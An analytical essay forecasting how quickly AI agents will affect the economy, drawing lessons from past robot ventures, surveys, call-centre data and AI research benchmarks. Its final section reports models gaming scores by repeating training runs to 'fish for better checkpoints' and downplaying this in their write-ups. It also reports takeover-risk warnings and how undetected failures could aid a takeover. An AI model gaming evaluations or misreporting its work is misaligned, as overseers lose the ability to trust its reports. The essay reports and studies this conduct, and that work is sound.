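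AI's effect on profit may still be growing even though McKinsey's figure stayed flat at 37%, because a company counts the same whether it gained a little or a lot. But the share of respondents who reported a significant benefit and attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI also stayed flat, at about 6%. In March, Goldman Sachs likewise found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, though it found gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

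Both results are already somewhat old. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, they have roughly tripled since McKinsey's survey closed in June. The survey is good evidence that profits lag behind capability, but it doesn't show what companies will earn from the agents they have now.

Companies have tended to adopt AI sooner than they expected but reduce staff because of it more slowly than they expected. The Census figure for AI use is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had, and 39% now expect cuts. Robot ventures overestimated both sales and savings, so AI agents resemble them only in the overestimated savings.

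### Software

Programming suits AI agents unusually well. The code is already in files that an agent can open, automatic tests catch many mistakes, and a programmer can undo a bad change. Programmers also know how to connect agents to other programs. Gallup reports that 44% of employees in the technology sector used AI daily in August, compared with 8% to 17% in most other industries.

Tinkoff and colleagues found that 31% of large organisations were scaling coding agents. Across organisations of all sizes, 32% of respondents said their employer had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Such decisions are stronger evidence that the agents are useful than employees' opinions of their own productivity.

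Easy testing is probably only part of the explanation. Companies were about as likely to be scaling agents in knowledge management (11%) as in software engineering (10%). No automatic test can establish whether an agent has found the right company document, but the employee who asked for it can often tell at a glance. Ease of checking may therefore matter more than automatic testing.

McKinsey's respondents most often reported lower costs from AI in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing, not in software engineering, where adoption has been fast. Software teams may be using the time they save to write more software, which would show up as new products rather than as lower costs.

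### Call centres

Call-centre work also looks promising for AI because it consists of speech and text, companies have recordings of past calls, and call volume is high. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without an annual decline.

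The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. The evidence from middle-income countries is more convincing. Call-centre employment there kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell. Other white-collar work continued to grow, so a general slump doesn't explain the change.

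In the Philippines, however, contact-centre and business-process companies added about 60,000 jobs in 2025, a rise of 3.7% to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This doesn't contradict the global decline, because companies may be moving work from rich countries to the Philippines even as the total shrinks. The Philippine figure also stops at the end of 2025, while Revelio Labs found the steepest fall in its most recent quarter. Philippine hiring might also have been faster without AI.

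A 2025 study cited by The Straits Times found that AI assistance let support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour, so 87 people could do the work of 100. If every call centre had made this gain and the number of issues had stayed the same, call-centre employment would have fallen by 13%.

The actual fall is less than half as large, but the industry had been growing before it. If employment would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, it is now about 13% lower than it would have been. The figures are therefore compatible with AI that mostly helps people answer customers. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, predicts that agents will cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%, but the figures don't yet show an effect that large.

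### Agrawal's case for redesigning the whole system

Ajay Agrawal, a professor of entrepreneurship at the University of Toronto, told Rogelberg that individual gains add up to so little because "you need to redesign the whole system" to benefit fully from robots or AI. A robot in a cramped restaurant kitchen, for example, may slow down the cooks who have to walk around it.

*AI could fundamentally change the way systems are built*, by Agrawal, Goldfarb and Gans, gives the example of an AI that picks the best next lesson for each pupil. In an ordinary school, a fast pupil soon finishes the year's curriculum and has to wait, because the teacher is trained to teach only that year. The AI would be much more useful in a school where pupils moved between teachers according to what they needed to learn. Most of the work is in changing the timetable and the teachers' training, which a better AI wouldn't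 do.

#### A hospital with a better prediction

A more accurate AI can even make coordination harder. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, gives the example of a hospital that tests patients for heart attacks. Doctors can start with a less accurate stress test for about $4,000, or go straight to a $28,000 procedure that gives a definite answer. The example uses rough numbers for how much doctors and administrators value each choice.

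When a patient has a 15% chance of a heart attack, doctors and administrators both prefer to start with the stress test. If a better AI can identify patients with a 50% chance, doctors still slightly prefer the stress test, which they value at $125,450, against $122,000 for the direct procedure. Administrators now prefer the direct procedure, which they value at $9,250, against $8,557.50 for the stress test. The hospital may have to change its billing or the doctors' protection from liability to settle the disagreement, and it may decide that the AI isn't worth the conflict. If the AI could identify patients with a 99% chance, both groups would prefer the direct procedure.

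More capable AI isn't necessarily easier to adopt. An AI may be hardest to introduce when it is good enough to upset existing arrangements but not good enough to make the right choice obvious. The problem should be smaller where tasks are independent. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) finds that organisations divided into independent parts can adopt AI more easily, but lose the benefits of coordinating those parts.

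#### Evidence for redesign

McKinsey's survey partly supports Agrawal. Nearly three-quarters of the 92 respondents with large gains from AI said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429. Roughly 425 respondents had therefore seen a redesign. About 16% of them reported large gains, compared with about 2% of those who hadn't seen one. Redesign seems to help a great deal, or at least to accompany success, but most organisations that try it have not yet seen large gains.

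Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* suggests the opposite, since employees report larger gains where AI fits well into existing systems. Both findings can be true if leaving a workflow alone brings the quickest gains and changing it brings the largest.

Earlier technologies suggest that redesigning organisations takes years. Agrawal and colleagues cite research on hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Costs fell only after several years, and hospitals with few health IT workers nearby still had higher costs six years after adoption. AI agents may have an advantage because they can do some of the IT work those hospitals lacked workers for. But they can't make doctors and administrators agree, so the delay is likely to shrink most where the obstacle is technical.

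### Whether new companies can avoid the delay

One reply to Agrawal is that nobody has to redesign an old company if a new one can replace it. A company founded around AI has no old software to connect and no established jobs to rearrange. It can also expand much faster than a robot company, because copying software costs almost nothing, while every automated Sweetgreen restaurant needed its own machine.

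Running the copies costs money, however. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI. Michael Chui of McKinsey explains that the price of processing a given amount of text has fallen, but the amount companies process has risen even faster. This is a milder problem than Miso's losses on its robots, and 60% of respondents still expected to spend more on AI in the coming year.

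There is some evidence that AI-first companies need fewer people. In the working paper *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning compare American startups built around AI with others of the same age in the same industries. The AI startups in Y Combinator, a programme that funds young companies, were 25% smaller. They had proportionally fewer managers and entry-level workers, yet investors valued them about as highly. In a broader sample, the difference in size was 12%, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*

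The raw difference in Y Combinator is much larger, at about 13 employees against 42, but most of it disappears once Kim and Koning account for age and industry. Valuations are also a weak measure of success, as Zume's showed. And a startup with 13 employees hasn't shown that it can run a bank or a hospital, which would need licences and the public's trust. UNC Kenan-Flagler (2026) reports research with a similar finding, that startups' growth is becoming less closely tied to payroll size. Elena Simintzi, one of the researchers, expects "not more jobs, but more firms".

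New companies also need time to win customers. If AI-first companies had 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would reach half of it in five to six years. That would be very fast for an industry such as insurance, but much slower than the agents are improving.

Call centres are a good place to look for this kind of replacement because many companies already outsource their calls and could switch to an AI-first contractor without redesigning much of their own business. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that if AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, the losses should appear first in the Philippines and India. According to Fortune, he wrote on his blog that Philippine call-centre employment had instead nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. That total appears to include the country's wider outsourcing industry, and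 most of the period predates capable agents. The 3.7% growth in 2025 is better evidence that clients were not yet leaving in large numbers, though it too predates today's agents.

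## What the robot record should change in an AI forecast

AI agents share some of the problems that delayed the robot ventures, but nobody has to build or repair a machine for each agent. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much of the robots' history applies to agents and which predicted dates it should change. The argument for expecting the same delays depends on three premises, some stronger than others.

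### The three premises

The first premise, that robots were deployed long after their demonstrations or not at all, is true of most of the ventures. But the gap ranged from three years or less for Kiva's shelf-carrying robots to about eight years for Waymo's driverless cars, and Laundroid never went on sale. The record is a reason to expect a delay, but the gaps vary too much to support any particular length.

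The second premise was that robots underdelivered because of unreliability, edge cases, integration and cost. Those causes explain Laundroid and the slow spread of Amazon's Vulcan arms well. They explain Flippy and Kroger's closed grocery centres only if "cost" includes having too little work to pay for the equipment. The premise also leaves out cheaper alternatives, such as the Walmart employees who made Bossa Nova's shelf scanner unnecessary.

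The third premise, that AI agents face the same causes, is only partly true.

| Cause | Robots | AI agents | Likely delay for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Each failure takes up an attendant's time | Low success rates can pay if checking is quick | Much shorter for easily checked work |
| Edge cases | Often visible in advance, like a bottle of liquid | Often hidden in an unwritten rule, and copies fail together | Similar |
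| Integration | Fixtures, floor space, safety approval | Access to accounts, liability, changes to jobs | Shorter, since agents can do part of the work |
| Cost of each copy | Parts, installation and repairs | Computing | Much shorter |
| Too little work | Common | Common in small companies | Somewhat shorter |

AI agents will still take time to have an effect after they are demonstrated, but usually less time than robots did. The delay should be shortest for work that is easy to check, such as programming.

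### An invented forecast

Suppose a forecaster expects that by January 2028, AI agents will succeed half the time at preparing a small company's annual accounts. They also assume that accountancy firms will routinely use these agents six months later, and that employment in accountancy will visibly fall a year after that.

An AI forecast should first be corrected for reliability. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and agents follow Hamilton's version of the failure formula, they will need about 10 more months to succeed at the same task 80% of the time, and 37 to succeed 99% of the time. An accountant who checks every set of accounts might accept 80%, but a firm that sends accounts out unchecked would need at least 99%.

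The second correction is for the time integration takes. Suppose a firm needs a year to connect its records, settle liability and plan how to check the agents' work. Suppose also that 3% of firms use agents routinely at the deployment date, that this share doubles every year, and that the effect on employment becomes visible once the share reaches about a quarter. Reaching that level takes another three years.

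| | Original forecast | With checking (80%) | Without checking (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | January 2028 | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Reliable enough | Not considered | November 2028 | February 2031 |
| Deployment | July 2028 | November 2029 | February 2032 |
| Impact | July 2029 | November 2032 | February 2035 |

The capability date stays the same because none of these delays affects when an agent can first do the work. It should change only if the forecaster based it on a company's polished demonstration instead of on tests.

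In the last column, four of the seven years between capability and impact are the time accountancy firms take to change. If agents improved twice as fast after January 2028, impact would come about a year and a half sooner, in mid-2033. Firms could save up to another year by preparing before the agents were reliable enough. New firms built around agents might spread faster than old firms change, which would shorten the final three years.

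### How far the failures should move the odds

A forecaster who is unsure whether AI will change the economy slowly or quickly can treat the robot failures as evidence and use Bayes' rule:

new odds of a slow world = old odds × (chance of the failures in a slow world ÷ chance of the failures in a fast world)

Suppose failures like these had a 90% chance of happening in a slow world and a 70% chance in a fast one. Seeing them would multiply the odds of a slow world by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. That would raise the probability of a slow world from 50% to 56%, or from 20% to 24% for someone who started there.

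These failures should change an AI forecast only slightly, because they were likely whether transformative AI is near or far off. Most startups fail whatever they make, and burger machines could easily have disappointed in 2018 even if software transforms offices by 2030. Most of these robots also predate current AI models. Baxter, Laundroid and Zume's pizza line could not have used a model that recognises unfamiliar objects, so their failures are weak evidence about machines that can.

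A forecaster can derive the 70% figure by judging how relevant the old robots are to AI agents. If they are no guide, their failures were 90% likely in both worlds. If they are a good guide, the failures might have had only a 50% chance in a fast world. The forecaster then averages the two fast-world figures, weighted by how likely each case is. Equal weights give 70%.

| Chance that the robots are a good guide | Chance of the failures in a fast world | Ratio | Even odds become |
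|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 20% | 82% | 1.10 | 52% |
| 50% | 70% | 1.29 | 56% |
| 100% | 50% | 1.80 | 64% |

Even complete confidence in the comparison would move the forecast only to 64%. A much larger shift would be justified only if such failures were rare in scenarios where AI advances quickly, which is hard to believe given how often startups fail.

The failed companies shared investors, components and the same generation of software, so after the first few, each additional failure adds very little evidence. Counting ten failures separately, with a likelihood ratio of 1.29 each, would raise a 50% probability above 92%, which is too high. The successes also belong in the calculation, including Waymo's rapid growth from 2023 to early 2025.

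Evidence about agents themselves can justify a larger ratio. If the flat share of companies reporting any profit from AI was twice as likely in a slow world as in a fast one, that result alone would raise a forecaster's probability of a slow world from 56% to 72%. New robots could also be more informative than old ones. If humanoids running on today's models are still in pilots in 2030, after years of better software and generous funding, it will be much harder to blame old technology for the slow progress.

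### Brooks's four time scales

Rodney Brooks starts from a much stronger expectation of slow change. In his essay on four time scales, he argues that people make bad predictions by confusing processes that run at different speeds. New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can build within months. Software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years of use at scale.

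The software example is Linux, a free operating system that began in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Brooks attributes such delays to some businesses waiting to see how others fare and some not wanting to change how they work. Both reasons apply to AI agents. Twenty years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put wide use in 2042, and the economy would change shape in the 2070s at the earliest.

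AI agents may spread faster than Linux did because, unlike Linux, they can write the code that connects them to a company's old programs. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always make the mistake of thinking "this time is different", and people do often make it. Managers who prefer to wait would also still cause delays, so the agents' advantage is a reason to shorten Brooks's 20 years rather than ignore them.

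#### The forecasting record

Unlike most forecasters, Brooks published dated predictions, on 1 January 2018, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In the January 2026 scorecard, Brooks judged that they had held up well but were "a little too optimistic". According to Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 19 were still open by mid-2026, and the earliest of those concern 2030.

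Some of Brooks's successful predictions went against popular opinion. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, which annoyed some readers in 2018. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He also predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo served 15 cities in October 2026, so that prediction looks safe too.

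However, most of the predictions say something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so a forecaster who expected nothing ever to arrive could score just as well. The record is good evidence that many promised technologies arrive late, but weaker evidence about how late.

Scoring also involves judgment. Brooks predicted that no major American city would have driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, and he still lists that prediction as open. Many Waymo passengers would say they already use such taxis. Brooks objects that remote staff help the cars and that a Waymo once refused to stop at the right house. A stricter judge might count the prediction as a miss.

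The clearest surprise, by Brooks's own account, was SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later, growth of about 38% a year. Brooks had made no prediction about it, but he had not expected nearly that many launches. The rocket's record is a warning that even complicated hardware can spread quickly once it works and its maker has a use for it, since about half of the launches were for SpaceX itself.

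Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, without knowing that it would be large language models. His timing was good. But his predictions are mostly about cars, robots and rockets, so his record should count for more in a forecast about humanoids than in one about software agents.

### Organisations and physical work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree with Brooks that deployment is slow but expect AI to keep improving quickly. They call AI transformative and think the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

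Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years. They go further than many sceptics by asking whether better institutions could make the trials faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations. On this view the lag can change, unlike the 50 years in Brooks's essay. A forecast should therefore depend partly on what regulators and managers do, since a government that reformed drug trials would bring the impact date forward without any change in AI.

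Ioana Marinescu and Konrad Kording argued for the Brookings Institution in November 2025 that physical work limits the gains from cheap intelligence. If design, paperwork and management make up $100,000 of the price of a $400,000 house, for example, free intelligence cuts the price by 25%. An AI ten times cleverer can't cut it any further, because the other $300,000 pays for land, materials and bricklayers. The argument implies a limit on the size of AI's effect as well as its speed, and it applies as long as robots can't lay the bricks.

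### Whether Patel and Erdil disagree

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published, he gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

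These dates could both be right, because matching the best experts is a capability, while full automation also requires deployment. If Patel is right about 2030 and Erdil about 2040, the gap would be ten years, the same as the time between Amazon's first picking contest and the results from its Spokane warehouse. But Patel and Erdil also disagree about capability. Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

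The robot record can't settle a disagreement about capability. The evidence about agents is more relevant, and it gives one reason to doubt Patel's reasoning. Rapid progress in mathematics may not carry over to fields where even experts take months to agree on whether an answer is good.

### AI research inside AI companies

AI research is the strongest exception to the pattern seen with robots. An AI company that builds an agent can use it the same day. Its researchers keep their work in files the agent can read, know the agent's weaknesses, and need no contract with a supplier to settle who pays for mistakes. They also have an almost unlimited amount of work for it. Amazon had some of these advantages with its Vulcan robots, but it still had to build each robot arm.

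Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team looked for the effect at Anthropic, spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

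The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

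Unlike the lags in accountancy, this acceleration would bring forward the date when a capability arrives. A capability that was 24 months away at the old pace would be 22 months away at 1.1 times the pace, 12 months at twice the pace and about 8 months at 2.9 times. But a forecaster who extends a recent trend could count the same acceleration twice, because time horizons that double every 3.6 months may already reflect it.

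Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further, saying that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Compounding requires each improved model to speed up research by more than the last one did, and an estimate that could be as low as 1.1 can't establish that.

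#### TasteVal

Acceleration might not compound if agents are good at running experiments but poor at choosing them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of the ability to choose experiments by giving each model eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate agent wrote the code in every run. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip.

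At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. They compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

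Measured by the quality of their results at the end of the budget, the models improved much more slowly, doubling only every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have become much faster at matching a good researcher's results, but their advantage in going beyond those results is growing less quickly.

TasteVal's problems are also unusually convenient, because scoring typically takes under ten minutes and each problem comes with a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that measure in four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The human experts always had the measure, so they might also have done worse without it.

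None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented method, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. A week of work on one chip may be a poor setting for invention. The models did have a weakness in judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

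#### Choosing problems and finishing projects

TasteVal gave the models their problems, so it couldn't test whether they would choose good ones. Other tests suggest they are worse at this. In Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), models compared pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Similarly, in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

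Agents have also struggled with whole projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to find a new training method. Their results were compared with those of a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. After adjusting for slower training, the better model achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, apparently by copying older methods.

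Kapoor's team at Princeton gave an AI agent the research questions behind two human-written papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing to write its own papers on them. The original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a repost of a Nature article. The agent ran hundreds of experiments in a few days and handled the engineering well, but it settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed.

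These tests mostly used models from the summer of 2026 or earlier, and such results go out of date quickly. The results are compatible with METR's finding, because if agents run experiments well but people still choose the questions, research can go twice as fast without going fifty times as fast. The most important thing for a forecaster to watch is whether agents get better at choosing questions, because that would remove the step that still depends on people.

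### Whether automated research would help robots

If AI makes research much faster, robots might improve quickly enough to make past delays irrelevant. Work on robot software would speed up, since researchers can test much of it in simulation.

But some steps would still take time. Suppose that, of the ten years between Amazon's first picking contest and Vulcan's results, six went on software and four on building, installing and testing machines. If automated research did the software work five times as fast, the process would take 5.2 years. Even if the software work were instant, the process would take four years. This is Marinescu and Kording's argument applied to robots.

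Testing can be the slowest step where failures are rare and serious. At their February pace, Waymo's 3,000 cars could drive the 14 million miles needed for a minimal safety test in under a month. A startup with ten cars, each driven as much as one of Waymo's, would need 20 years. The startup could shorten that by buying more cars, but better AI wouldn't help much unless regulators accepted simulated miles.

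Agents would also need to choose physical experiments well. In Reilly, Damon and McKinnon's *LabBench* (2026), agents read the records of real biology projects and decided what the laboratory should do next. The two best models met about 41% of the criteria, which were drawn from the laboratories' own decisions. GPT-6 Astra took a median of five minutes per decision and Claude Opus 5.5 took 35. That difference hardly matters if an experiment takes two weeks, but a wrong choice wastes all of that time. One-sentence hints helped the agents considerably, so they seem to have the knowledge but not use it reliably.

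Factories are the last constraint. In the first nine months of 2026, companies shipped humanoids at a rate of about 50,000 a year. If output doubled every year, it would take nearly eight years to reach 10 million a year. If AI helped companies design factories and find suppliers so well that output doubled every six months, it would take about four. Automated research could therefore cut the robots' delays by half or more, but forecasters who expect robots to take over most physical work within two years of an advance in software need to explain who would build them.

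### Slow economic effects and high risk

Small economic effects don't show that AI is safe. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

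There is small-scale evidence of that behaviour. In Owen and Bye's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Claude Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the leading models they checked, which they attribute partly to careful design of the tasks and instructions. Even when a model does cheat on a score, that is far less extreme than seizing power.

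Christiano's three years could pass before most accountancy firms finish connecting their records. A takeover would need a sufficiently capable model with enough access, but not customers, working robots or a change in the employment figures. AI companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else can buy them. The risk therefore depends mainly on when models become capable enough and on their deployment inside a few companies, where integration takes the least time.

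The robots' reliability problems offer some reassurance. Taking over would be a very long task with many steps, and an AI that made an obvious mistake early on might not get a second chance. But this protection depends on people noticing the mistakes. If failures go undetected, an attacker may be able to use an AI that succeeds only 1% of the time, even though a restaurant couldn't use a robot that unreliable. In 100 independent attempts, that AI would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

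METR judges the two questions separately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Neither judgment depended on how many businesses were making money from AI. It is reasonable to add years to a forecast of job losses because of what happened to the robots, but not to a forecast of Christiano's risk.
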